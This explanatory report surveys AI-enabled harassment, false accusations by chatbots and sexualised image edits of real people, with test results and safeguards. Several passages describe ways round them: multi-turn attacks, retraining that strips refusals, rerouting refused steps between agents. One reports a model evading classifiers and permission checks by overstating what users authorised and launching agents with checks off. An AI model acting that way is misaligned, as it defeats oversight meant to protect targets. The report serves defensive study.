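| Detector | Harassing messages caught (of 40) | False alarms (of 7,485) | Share of alarms that were correct |
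|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage language model | 24 | 109 | 18% |
| Toxicity classifier | 13 | 135 | 9% |
| Thirty classifiers voting | 16 | 82 | 16% |

The language model caught the most harassment, but more than four in five of the messages it flagged were not harassing. Although its overall accuracy was 98%, a detector that flagged nothing would have scored over 99% because so few of the messages were harassing.

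The messages it missed tended to be indirect. One called all of a girl's pictures hideous (the researchers paraphrased it to protect the volunteers), and another described loathing someone for years. Neither was addressed to its target, and abusive requests to chatbots usually aren't either.

These scores probably overstate somewhat how well the detector works. The researchers refined their prompts over dozens of rounds using results from the same labelled messages, so the detector might do worse on new ones. With only 40 cases, the true share of cases it would catch could plausibly be between about 45% and 74%. The comparison changed both the model and the amount of context, so it doesn't show how much the 50 earlier messages helped.

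People also found the task hard. The two labellers agreed on 97.2% of messages, mostly because nearly all of the messages were harmless. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. If people who have read the conversation can't agree on which messages are harassment, a company has no clear standard for its classifier to match.

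### Why most alarms can be false

Harassment is rare compared with everything else that people ask of AI systems, and this alone can swamp a good classifier with false positives. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on three numbers:

Precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1−p))

Here s is the share of abusive requests the classifier catches, f is the share of harmless requests it flags, and p is the share of all requests that are abusive.

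Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which one in 2,000 is abusive. That makes 5,000 abusive requests and 9,995,000 harmless ones. A classifier that catches 90% of the abuse raises 4,500 correct alarms. If it also flags 1% of the harmless requests, it raises 99,950 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms are correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% reduces the false alarms to 9,995, but most alarms are still false, with only about 31% correct.

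Real classifiers may do worse. Lu and colleagues' detector caught 60% of the harassment in their test and flagged about 1.5% of harmless messages. If one request in 2,000 were abusive, a detector with those rates would be right about 2% of the time when it flagged a request. The share was higher in their test because harassment was more common, at one message in 188.

A company can also raise precision by acting only on the alarms it is most confident about, but it then misses more of the abuse. Lermen and colleagues found that the same trade-off favours attackers. Even if only one anonymous profile in 10,000 had a match in their data, their method could identify about 9% of the people who had one, with nine in ten of its guesses correct, by not guessing about the rest. An attacker loses little by skipping the difficult cases, but a company that skips them leaves those targets unprotected.

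### Refusing, warning and human review

In the first version of the invented example, a company that refused every flagged request would turn away 22 honest users for each abusive one. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the honest users lose. They lose little if they wanted a private individual's home address, but a lot if they are victims who need help with a police report.

A warning delays an honest user by a few seconds. It might make someone who is writing in anger stop and think, but it will not deter a stalker who has planned ahead, and he will learn from it which wording to avoid next time.

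If human reviewers spent two minutes checking each of the 104,450 alarms, the work would fill about 435 eight-hour days, or about 60 with the lower false positive rate. They would spend most of that time reading the private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong. They also wouldn't necessarily decide better than the software, because a reviewer who sees only the request about Nora Vexley has no more information about who sent it than the model does.

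A second automatic check can remove some false alarms before anyone reads them. In Lu and colleagues' detector, the second stage cut false alarms from 156 to 109, which is useful but far short of the tenfold improvement in the example.

Changing which requests the company checks can help more than improving the classifier. Suppose it checks 10,000 requests from accounts that someone has already reported, and one in 20 is abusive. The original classifier, with its 1% false positive rate, would correctly flag 450 requests and wrongly flag 95, a precision of about 83%. Human review makes much more sense at that precision, and so does acting quickly on complaints from targets.

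### What more context would add, and what it would cost

A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could connect the questions about night shifts, parking and the apology. Account monitoring could do the same even if the model had no memory. Both require storing what people type, which includes confessions, medical worries and women's plans to leave violent partners. A partner who gets into the account, or a hacker who breaks into the company's systems, could read these records.

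Companies can try to study how people use their AI systems without having staff read the conversations. Anthropic's tool Clio, for example, uses Claude to summarise conversations and leave out identifying details. When Pham and colleagues tested Clio's method on text containing unusual names, those names were up to four times more likely to appear in the output if the text also contained something that looked like an instruction, such as a user's request to keep a certain word unchanged. A leaked name may belong to someone who has never used the product.

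Identity checks would only establish who is making a request. They could confirm that the person asking for Nora Vexley's posts is Nora Vexley. A press card would show that another requester is a journalist, but not why he is interested in her. Checks would also discourage people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as victims hiding from someone.

If companies shared records, they could detect a harassment campaign spread over several services. They would also create a central list of who has been asking about whom, which would be valuable to stalkers and to governments looking for a journalist's sources.

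Once a target has reported a user, the company can store the target's name and check that user's later requests for it. This requires collecting less data than monitoring everyone. According to Jane Doe, OpenAI already had the information it needed to do this in her case. But someone could file a false complaint to have a critic watched, and a banned user can open a new account. This method also can't help people who don't know that anyone is asking about them.

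## What reduces abusive and false text about real people, and what do tests show?

AI companies combine several safeguards against abusive text because no single one reliably recognises when a request targets someone. They train models to refuse abusive requests, and they also filter messages, review conversations and accounts, and restrict what agents can do. False statements need other remedies because models often make them in response to innocent questions.

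### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training makes a model likely to decline harmful requests but does not guarantee that it will. Companies publish some of their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reported a perfect score on a standard test of hateful content that included threatening harassment. Scores were much lower in an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card, for which OpenAI used harder prompts based on cases that its existing models handled badly. The August version of GPT-5 scored 0.653 out of 1 on threatening harassment. The October version scored 0.706 on threatening harassment, 0.853 on non-violent hate and 0.908 on personal data.

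OpenAI warned that these error rates do not represent ordinary use, so the three-in-ten rate for harassment does not show how often ChatGPT mishandled users' harassing requests. Harassment may have been harder for the model than the other subjects, or OpenAI may have collected harder prompts for it. OpenAI's newer models seem to have improved. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled difficult requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. The improvement extended to serious cases in which the danger comes from the context rather than an explicit request, as it often does in harassment.

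Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers both kinds of error. Anthropic tested harmful and harmless requests in seven languages, with and without the instructions the model receives on the company's website, claude.ai.

| Result for Claude Fable 5.1 | Without added instructions | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmless answer | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | 0% | 0.34% |

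The website's instructions cut harmful answers from about one in 19 to about one in 213, but caused a few needless refusals. Other businesses that build on the model write their own instructions, so their customers may not get the same protection. The scores combine 16 policy areas and do not show how the model handles harassment alone. However, targeted violence was one of the areas in which it did worse than the previous model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic has since released an upgrade, described in its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

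Models may also refuse less often when they act than when they only write. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 110 malicious tasks, each in four variants, with simulated tools for searching, emailing and posting. Ten of the tasks were in a harassment category. The study also included 76 similar requests that needed only a written answer. GPT-4o refused 73% of the written requests and 50% of the agent tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 96% and 89%. Refusal training at the time probably focused on chat. In some runs GPT-4o began a task and then sent the target a respectful message instead of the derogatory one requested.

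Among these 2024 models, Mistral Large 2 refused about 1% of the malicious tasks in the main test, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85%. The company that trains a model therefore has a lot of influence over how easily someone can misuse it.

### Filters on requests and answers

A company can update a classifier without retraining the main model. Some classifiers accept a written policy, so a school could write a rule to flag any insult about a named pupil. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) evaluates two open-weight models of this type, called gpt-oss-safeguard.

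Filters work best on messages that are abusive in themselves. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) found that they do much less when a user spreads a harmful task over several innocent-looking messages. The study compared three defences on Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model, using an automated attacker that pursued each AgentHarm task over a whole conversation. The table gives the average fall in the model's task scores across seven languages.

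| Defence | Fall on harmful tasks | Fall on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter on requests | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service, on requests and answers | 10.0% | 0.3% |
| A safety instruction given to the model itself | 37.3% | 5.8% |

Prompt Guard looks for attempts to manipulate a model, not for harassment, so its poor result is unsurprising. The moderation service covers harassment, but the text it checked looked mostly harmless. It was also weaker in some languages, with a fall of 12.5% in English but only 2.4% in Telugu.

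The safety instruction probably worked better because the model could weigh it against the whole conversation and its task. Even with the instruction, the model still scored about 41 out of 100 on harmful tasks in English, down from about 68. The effect of such instructions also varies by model. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that a short instruction to refuse malicious requests cut GPT-4o's score from 48% to 17%, but Mistral Large 2's only from 82% to 69%.

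A company could make its filters stricter, but because harassment is rare, most of the additional alarms would be false.

### Checks on whole conversations

Talokar and colleagues also measured how much more harm an agent does when the attacker can keep talking to it. They compared one direct request with conversations in which the attacker could try up to ten plans, each with up to ten messages. Scores run from 0 to 100 and reflect how much of each harmful task the agent completed.

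| Model | One request | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 32.3 |

Part of the increase comes from the number of attempts, because the researchers kept the best result from up to ten plans but made only one direct request. A determined harasser would also make repeated attempts and keep the best result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed less of the harmful work than any other model tested, but its score doubled, so testing only single requests would have made it look much safer than it was.

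Changing the language made less difference than earlier research on chatbots had suggested. The researchers tested three of the models in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences between languages. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, but Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu.

These tasks range from fraud to drug dealing. Padhi, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested harassment alone in *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents*. One AI agent played a harasser and another played the victim for up to ten turns. The researchers generated the opening messages from real abusive posts on Instagram and Twitter, and another model judged whether each reply was harassment and of what kind. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

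| Set-up | Llama: conversations with harassment | Gemini: conversations with harassment |
|---|---|---|
| Told only to play a harasser with a goal | 64% | 39% |
| Other changes, without retraining | 57–64% | 81–100% |
| Retrained on abusive conversations | 96–97% | 95–99% |

After the researchers retrained them, both models harassed the victim almost every time, and Llama's refusals fell from about 11% to about 1%. Llama is an open-weight model, so its developer can't prevent such retraining. Gemini's weights are not public, but Google offered retraining as a service, so it could have checked the training data or the finished model.

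In the plain set-up, Gemini harassed the victim in 39% of conversations, less often than Llama. The study's summary instead compares 99.33% for the retrained Gemini with 98.46% "without tuning", a figure from one of the altered set-ups. This makes it look as though Gemini had almost no safeguards before retraining.

Checking only the first message is not enough, because abuse can start or increase later in a conversation. In the plain set-up, Llama's first abusive message came after 1.4 turns on average and Gemini's after 3.7. In the altered set-ups without retraining, Llama's insults fell from about 41% of first turns to 13% of fifth turns, while Gemini's rose from 48% to 73%. A filter that became less strict after a harmless start would have missed much of Gemini's abuse.

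Insults and general hostility were far more common than sexual harassment, which appeared in fewer than 1% of conversations in the plain set-up. Padhi and colleagues think developers have concentrated on preventing sexual and racial abuse because it carries the greatest legal and reputational risk. That is plausible, but the roles and opening messages may also have prompted insults more often than sexual remarks.

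Both models are now several generations old. Anthropic's more recent tests, from 2026, also use long conversations in which one Claude model plays a user who gradually steers another towards harm. Without added instructions, Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.1) did worse than its predecessor on tracking and surveillance, the area closest to stalking. Reviewers found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes agreed to something it had earlier refused. The instructions on claude.ai helped close the gap.

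A system that checks whole conversations can look for such reversals. It could compare each new request with earlier refusals, or periodically summarise what the user seems to be trying to do and to whom. It must also allow victims to discuss what is happening to them. *HRGuard* (2026), which presents a check on manipulation in personal relationships, includes a test of 1,000 five-turn conversations for this purpose. In some, a manipulator asks for increasingly practical help with timing, personalised messages or concealment. In others, a victim asks an agent to interpret or document repeated pressure. Half of the conversations are reworded versions of the other half, so the test can also show whether a system is reacting to particular phrases.

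### Monitoring accounts

Account monitoring covers users who spread their requests over several chats. OpenAI describes such a system for GPT-6 Astra, which combines model refusals, automatic classifiers and later investigation of suspicious use. The company has improved how its safeguards use context from several conversations, and it is more cautious with accounts it considers risky.

OpenAI developed these measures against hacking, and they may work less well against harassment. Someone who asks for help breaking into computers usually leaves technical evidence, and the request is suspicious whoever the victim is. A series of questions about one woman may be innocent, so monitoring works best after she has complained, as Jane Doe did.

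### Limits on what agents can post and send

An agent that can write an abusive message but cannot send it does less harm. The simplest limit is to require the user's approval before the agent emails a stranger or publishes anything about a named person. That could have helped Shambaugh, but a user who wants to harass someone will approve the message.

Limits on an AI agent's messages work against both careless and malicious users. An email tool could stop an agent from writing to the same person more than twice without a reply, or from contacting someone's employer and relatives on the same day. The tool's provider can enforce these limits without judging whether a message is abusive. The limits would also block some legitimate users, such as a tenant trying to get a response from a landlord, but they could still write the third email themselves.

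The limits have to be enforced outside the model, for example by a mail server that rejects the third message, so that they hold whatever the model does. During internal use, Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started other agents with permission checks switched off. These incidents made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and in each one the model was trying to finish the user's task.

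Many systems divide a job among several agents, which creates further gaps. In *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) tested five designs on four sets of harmful tasks, including AgentHarm. In one example, the coordinating agent recognised a request as malicious, but the agent below it received only one step and carried it out. In another system, the coordinator missed the problem. When one agent refused, the coordinator passed the work to another, which completed it.

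Arora and colleagues found that designs that give each agent only a tiny step of the task hide the harmful purpose and are less robust. In a harassment campaign, one agent might look up where a woman works while another sends an email to that address, and neither step looks abusive by itself. A safer design would stop the whole job if any agent refused, and would show the original request to the agent that sends the final message. Arora and colleagues also found that simple safety instructions helped significantly.

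### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests use invented targets because nobody should test a harassment tool on an unwilling person. AgentHarm contains no real names or addresses, and the victim in Padhi and colleagues' study was a language model. An agent that looks up an invented person finds only what the researchers wrote, so the tests can't show whether it would recognise a private individual or how much damaging material it would find about one. Using famous people has a different drawback, because a model already has information about them and its developer may have trained it to take particular care with them. Researchers could recruit volunteers, as Chen and colleagues did in their study of profiling.

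The tests also focus on abuse that is easy to recognise. Padhi and colleagues sorted harassment into eight categories, including insults, threats, sexual harassment and flooding someone with messages. None covers false accusations or publishing someone's home address. A calmly worded, invented story about a teacher's misconduct could therefore count as harmless.

High scores also do not guarantee safety in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in the company's alignment tests does not show that a model is reliable in every setting. The same caution applies to harassment tests, in which the requests come mostly from other AI models.

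### How a model comes to accuse an innocent person

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, based on the text so far and what it learned in training. A name is often weak evidence about which person the text concerns. Jeffery Battle, an American aerospace educator, sued Microsoft in 2023, complaining that its search engine Bing had combined his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war against the United States. The summary was wrong because it presented accurate information about two men as if it described one.

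A model can also identify the right person and event but confuse the person's role. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had helped expose a bribery scandal. In 2023 he learned that ChatGPT was saying he was one of the guilty parties and had gone to prison. His name appeared near words such as "bribery" and "convicted" in many true reports, and a model that has learned those associations can easily produce a false sentence from them. Whistleblowers, witnesses, victims and court reporters all face this risk.

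Leading questions make such errors more likely. In 2023 Volokh asked ChatGPT for at least five examples of sexual harassment by American law professors, with quotations from newspapers. His wording implied that five suitable cases existed. One of the answers was a false claim that Jonathan Turley, a professor at George Washington University, had harassed a student on a trip to Alaska. The trip never took place, and the *Washington Post* article cited as the source did not exist.

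Systems with web search invent fewer articles, but they can misread real ones. For example, a news report might name a shop manager as the person who called the police about a theft, and an assistant might name him as the suspect and link to the report. Many readers will take the link as proof without opening it, so the link can make the false accusation more convincing.

### Checking an accusation before making it

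Grounding means retrieving documents and having the model base its answer on them. It helps most when reliable information is easy to find, as it is for a mayor. For a private individual, the search may return nothing, a page about somebody else, or a single malicious post. Because the answer depends on the quality of what is online, a harasser who publishes a lie in enough places may get an assistant to repeat it.

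After the model drafts an answer, a second process can check its citations by splitting the answer into separate claims and comparing each one with the passage it cites. For an accusation, the passage has to support three things: that the event happened, that this person played the role described, and that the person in the passage is the one the user asked about. The check could catch the error about the shop manager, because the report supports the event but not his role. It would have more trouble with two men with the same name, because a report about the wrong man may support the claim. It also can't detect errors in the report itself.

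The safest remedy is for a model not to make any serious accusation without a reliable source. For example, it could answer other questions about a builder but report finding no good evidence of fraud. This rule would also leave out some true allegations, particularly ones that newspapers never covered. Users' own accusations need different treatment, because a model can help a woman describe what her landlord did without presenting her account as established fact.

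Developers have to decide how cautious a model should be, and newer models are not always more cautious. When Anthropic tested its models on factual questions without search, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower. That tradeoff may be reasonable for questions about rivers or football results, where a wrong answer does little harm. But a false claim that someone is a sex offender can get them fired or put them in danger, so a model should need much stronger evidence for accusations than for other claims.

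### Blocking a name

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names, including Hood's and Turley's. A filter outside the model appeared to be blocking any answer that contained them. One of the names was "David Mayer", which many people share. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged that name by mistake, and ChatGPT soon started writing it again.

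Blocking a name is quick and works regardless of what the model has learned. It may be the only same-day remedy for someone whom a chatbot keeps calling a criminal. But it also blocks all true statements that name the person, and it affects everyone with the same name. A teacher could not use the chatbot to sort a class list that included a blocked name, and anyone could stop it from summarising a web page by adding a blocked name to the page. Blocking the name would not stop a false story that identified the person only by job and town.

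Web search, expressions of uncertainty and questions about which person the user means come closest to replacing a block. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, often waited for the user to clarify an ambiguous query before answering. These methods preserve far more useful information than a block does, but they only reduce the chance of a false claim. A narrower filter could address the remaining risk by stopping an answer only when it links a particular person to a particular false accusation. ChatGPT could then discuss Hood's work as mayor and his part in exposing the scandal, while the filter would stop the false claim that he served a prison sentence.

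### Why a false claim is hard to remove

A language model has no separate entry for a person's criminal record that someone could find and correct, as a database does. Training spreads what the model learns across billions of numbers, each of which also affects its answers on many other subjects. Researchers can adjust some of these numbers to change a single fact, but the old claim may return when a user rephrases the question or asks in another language. The adjustment can also damage related knowledge. For example, trying to remove the link between Hood and bribery might erase the fact that he reported the bribery.

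In many cases, the false claim was never in the training data, so deleting a document would not help. The model combines true pieces into the false claim, and may do so in one answer out of fifty. Retraining the model from scratch would be extremely expensive and could produce a different error about the same person.

This randomness also makes a correction hard to verify. If a model makes an accusation in 2% of its answers and a repair changes nothing, someone who asks ten times afterward still has about an 82% chance of not seeing it. It would take about 150 answers without the accusation to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below 2%, and that covers only one wording of the question. The person accused usually can't run such tests automatically, as a company can.

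European data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, but the methods a company can use to comply are imperfect. It can correct what its search system retrieves, filter out the particular accusation, and add examples to the next round of training. None of these methods changes copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

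## What stops a model from making or spreading sexualised images of a real person?

Suppose a man uploads a photo of a colleague at an office party and asks an AI image editor to put her in lingerie. The company running the editor can check the photo when it arrives, limit what its model can draw, and inspect the result before he receives it. If the picture spreads anyway, hidden marks and digital fingerprints can help other companies recognise it.

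### Checking the photo at upload

Software can find a face in a photo quickly and with little computing power, so an editor can apply stricter rules to any picture of a person. It is much harder to tell whether the face belongs to a real person. Developers train image generators to produce pictures that resemble real photographs, so each new model's pictures lack some of the flaws that showed the last model's were generated. Real photos also look less natural than they used to, because phones smooth skin and social networks compress files. An edited photo can also combine a real face with an invented body. *Seeing the Edit* (2026), a study of how to detect such changes, includes 308 edits that left no visible evidence.

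The safest rule is to treat every realistic face as real. A user loses little if an image-editing model does not undress an invented woman, but a real woman could suffer serious harm if the model treated her as invented.

Age is also difficult to judge from a picture. An age-estimation model can be several years out, so a company that wants to protect 17-year-olds has to set its cut-off well above 18. Some adults will then be treated as children, but this does little harm with photos of real people, because an image editor should refuse to sexualise adults without their consent anyway. The estimate matters more in products that allow sexual pictures of invented adults. Safeguards can also protect some children less than others. Meta's image generator was less likely to refuse requests for "seductive" Black girls than for White or Asian girls, according to *Adultification Bias in LLMs and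 Text-to-Image Models* (2025).

The problem appears to be growing in Britain. In the first half of 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that works to remove child abuse imagery, acted on 268 reports from under-18s involving suspected faked images of themselves, compared with 221 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may not have been made with AI.

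A company could also let people enrol their faces for protection, convert each face into a list of numbers, and compare every uploaded photo with those lists. It would then refuse to edit the office-party photo even if the man claimed to have his colleague's permission. But she would have to know about the scheme, enrol with every company that offers an editor, and trust each of them with her biometric data. Celebrities have staff to do this, but they are a small part of the problem. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected requests that people sent to image editors on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, and only 3.6% concerned recognisable individuals.

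### Limiting what the model can draw

A developer can try to prevent a model from learning about nudity at all. A classifier scores each training picture for sexual content, and the developer discards those above a threshold. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, but its threshold was so strict that it also removed many ordinary pictures of people. Users complained that the model drew people badly, and the company loosened the filter in the next version, two weeks later.

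Filtering also matters for children's safety, because a model that has learned both adult nudity and what children look like can combine them. But it would not stop a model from showing the woman at the office party in lingerie. Swimwear and underwear appear in huge numbers of ordinary photographs, and a developer who removed all those photographs would lose much of what the model needs to learn about bodies.

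Concept erasure changes a trained model to stop it drawing a chosen concept, such as nudity. The developer has the model draw a nude person and adjusts its internal numbers until the result resembles what it would have drawn without the word "nude". The model should otherwise work as before. However, researchers have repeatedly recovered supposedly erased concepts, because a model can often produce the same picture from different words.

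*Modal Aphasia* (2025) showed a similar weakness in refusal training, using feet as a harmless substitute for unsafe content. The researchers trained several copies of a model to refuse requests for pictures of feet. The copies refused most requests that used the word "feet", but only one ever refused a request that used a rare expression for feet. A developer who had never heard the expression would not have known to test for it.

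Many popular models seem to have no effective protection against making sexualised images of real people. When Bouchaud and Semenzin asked nine leading image-editing models on Hugging Face to undress an AI-generated person, seven did so. They used a simple request and did not try to get around safeguards.

### Comparing the result with the original

An output classifier can catch a nude image however the user worded the request. But a simple nudity detector would probably allow a lingerie picture, because a clothing advertisement may legitimately show a woman in underwear.

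An image editor has an advantage here because it can compare the edited image with the original photo to check whether the face is the same and the person is wearing less. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) used similar measurements to test whether people can protect their own photos. It combined a detector for naked body parts with a measure of exposed skin, and used face recognition to judge whether the person was still recognisable. A company could run the same checks on its own product and block any edit that keeps the face but removes the clothes.

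This would also block some legitimate edits, such as a shop changing the swimsuit on a fashion model it has hired. The shop could show the company its contract with the model, which the man at the office party could not do. If the user describes the woman in words and uploads nothing, there is no original image to compare with the result.

### The same request to several systems

In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI image editors check the picture as well as the instruction. They collected 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures in 11 categories, including sexual content, violence and hate, and paired each picture with nine instructions. Some instructions were harmless, such as improving the quality, while others were to obscure something sensitive or make the content more harmful. The table shows how often each system blocked the edit.

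| System | Harmful instruction | Harmless instruction, unsafe picture | Legitimate edits blocked by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | 87.1% | 24.2% | 14.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT Image | 81.6% | 22.4% | 11.5% |
| Qwen, on Alibaba's service | 7.2% | 12.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen, downloaded | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini and GPT Image responded mainly to the written instruction. When it was harmful, they refused almost equally often whether the picture was safe or unsafe. GPT Image refused one harmful instruction every time but allowed another in a third of cases, although OpenAI's own moderation tool had given both the same risk score. Yang and colleagues suspect that particular keywords triggered the refusals.

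Sexual pictures were the main exception. Gemini allowed 65.2% of edits to the safe pictures in that category but only 24.4% of edits to the unsafe ones, probably because nudity detectors are more mature than other detectors. This helps when the uploaded picture is already sexual, but a nudification request usually starts with an ordinary photo, so the company has to recognise the danger from the instruction or the result.

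The systems also blocked some attempts to reduce harm. Gemini and GPT Image each refused about a fifth of requests to obscure or anonymise something in an unsafe picture. A woman who wants to blur an intimate image before giving it to her employer as evidence could get the same refusal as someone trying to make it more explicit.

The study tested models from 2025. It recorded whether a system returned a picture, not what the picture showed, so some of the allowed edits may have been harmless. It also covered many subjects other than real people.

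In early 2026, Reuters tested whether chatbots would edit images of real people to sexualise them. Its reporters often told the chatbots that the person had not agreed or would be humiliated. In the first round, Grok produced 45 sexualised images, 31 of them after such a warning, according to Malwarebytes. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced them for 29 of 43 requests in the second round, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests every time. Reuters did not ask for full nudity and Grok did not produce any, although some later coverage described the results as "nudes".

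Grok clearly had weaker safeguards than its rivals, but its rivals' perfect refusal rates probably make them look safer than they were. A filter that relies on words should work well when the user says he lacks consent, but few real abusers would say that. In December 2025 *Wired* found that people were using Gemini and ChatGPT to turn photos of fully clothed women into bikini pictures, according to Mwende's *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (2025). In October 2026 security researchers found a way past the nudity filters on newer image models from Google and OpenAI, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026).

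### Degrading pictures of clothed people

Many sexualised edits leave the person dressed. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined about 50,000 image-generation conversations with Grok on X, of which roughly 1,500 led to non-consensual intimate imagery. Users asked Grok to remove clothing or increase nudity in only 42.2% of those 1,500. They asked for a sexualised outfit in more than half, and for a different pose or camera angle in a fifth. A rule that covered only nudity would have missed most of these requests.

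An image can humiliate someone without being sexual. In October 2026 a *Guardian* reporter asked chatbots to remove a hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman, according to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026). ChatGPT and Grok complied, and Gemini did so after the reporter reworded the request. ChatGPT and Grok refused to remove a woman's dress, and ChatGPT explained that this would expose the body, whereas a hijab was a head covering. For a woman who never shows her hair to strangers, removing the hijab also exposes something she has chosen to keep private.

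Companies also differ over degrading scenes. IBTimes UK reported that when *Wired* requested scenes of celebrities held captive by a giant, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused, while Gemini rejected one request and carried out another. Claude's refusal is weak evidence about image safeguards because Claude does not generate images.

Filters for other kinds of degrading pictures seem to be even less developed. *AnimalFarm* (2026) tested image models with requests for hateful pictures of cartoon-like animals, and 88.3% of the requests produced one. OpenAI's GPT Image 2, the most restrictive model, still produced one for at least two-thirds of the requests. The pictures showed no real people, but someone could use the same kind of image to mock a named classmate.

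A company could use a second model to judge whether an edit would humiliate the person shown. This would cover far more than a list of garments, but it would involve questions about jokes, religion and taste that people disagree about.

### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark is a faint pattern that a generator spreads across a picture. People can't see it, but the right software can detect it. Google's Nano Banana image model adds one called SynthID, which is designed to survive common changes to the picture, according to *Seeing the Edit*. Provenance records in the C2PA format are easier to lose because they are attached to the file as extra data, which a screenshot doesn't copy.

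Watermarks and fingerprints don't prevent the harm, but both can help trace a picture. If a watermark shows which company's tool made the picture, the person pictured knows where to complain, and the company may be able to find the account responsible. A company could also keep a fingerprint of every picture its model makes and check reported images against that record. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) describes a related approach.

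The main weakness of watermarking is that many generators don't add a watermark, and the user of a downloaded model can often switch it off. A missing watermark therefore does not show that a picture is real.

### How hash matching works

Hash matching finds further copies of a picture that someone has already reported. One widely used method is PDQ, which Meta developed. pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), the documentation for one version of the software, describes how it turns a picture into a fingerprint:

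1. It shrinks the picture and converts it to shades of grey.
2. It blurs the result and reduces it to 64 by 64 points.
3. It describes the broad pattern of light and dark with 256 numbers.
4. It replaces each number with a 1 or a 0, depending on whether the number is above or below the median.

The software compares two pictures by counting how many of the 256 binary digits, or bits, in their fingerprints differ. It treats the pictures as a match if 31 or fewer bits differ. Two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128, because each bit has an even chance of being the same.

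The example below uses invented fingerprints of only 16 digits, with a threshold of two.

| Picture | Fingerprint | Digits that differ from the reported picture | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported fake | 1011 0010 1110 0101 | | |
| The same fake, saved at lower quality | 1011 0010 1100 0101 | 1 | Yes |
| A new fake of the same woman | 0110 1011 0010 1101 | 8 | No |

Saving a picture at lower quality hardly changes its pattern of light and dark, so the copy still matches the original's fingerprint. A new fake of the same person has a different pose and background, and therefore a different pattern. The fingerprint contains no information about who is in the picture, and nobody can add a new fake's fingerprint to a database before the fake exists.

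By the end of 2025, X was already taking part in StopNCII, the main hash-matching service for adults' intimate images. That could not stop Grok from posting newly generated pictures on X a few weeks later, because none of them had a hash in the database.

Hash matching works well for known images. The IWF offers smaller platforms a service that compares uploads with its database of child abuse imagery. By the end of 2025, the service had checked more than 12.5 million files and found over 16,000 matches, about one in 780, according to IWF's *How We Work With Companies*.

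Heavy editing can change a fingerprint enough to avoid a match. Fingerprints also need to be kept secure, because a leaked database could expose some of the people it was meant to protect. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) showed that an attacker could recover some information about original pictures from their fingerprints, including those made with PDQ.

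### What StopNCII asks of a victim

The British charity SWGfL runs StopNCII, which it developed with Meta. A person selects the image on her own phone or computer, and the software creates a fingerprint of it there. Only the fingerprint leaves the device. Participating companies compare it with pictures on their services and remove any match that breaks their rules.

According to StopNCII's *FAQ*, people can use the service only for images of themselves. They must have been over 18 when the image was made and must have a copy of it. The image has to be nude, partly nude or sexual, and deepfakes qualify. Under-18s can use a separate service, Take It Down.

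She also has to keep her case number and PIN, because she needs them to withdraw the fingerprints and StopNCII can't recover them. If more pictures appear, she has to open a new case. Someone who knows a fake exists but has no copy can't use the service. A woman whose hijab someone has edited out of an otherwise ordinary photo can't use it either, because StopNCII doesn't accept images that are only culturally sensitive.

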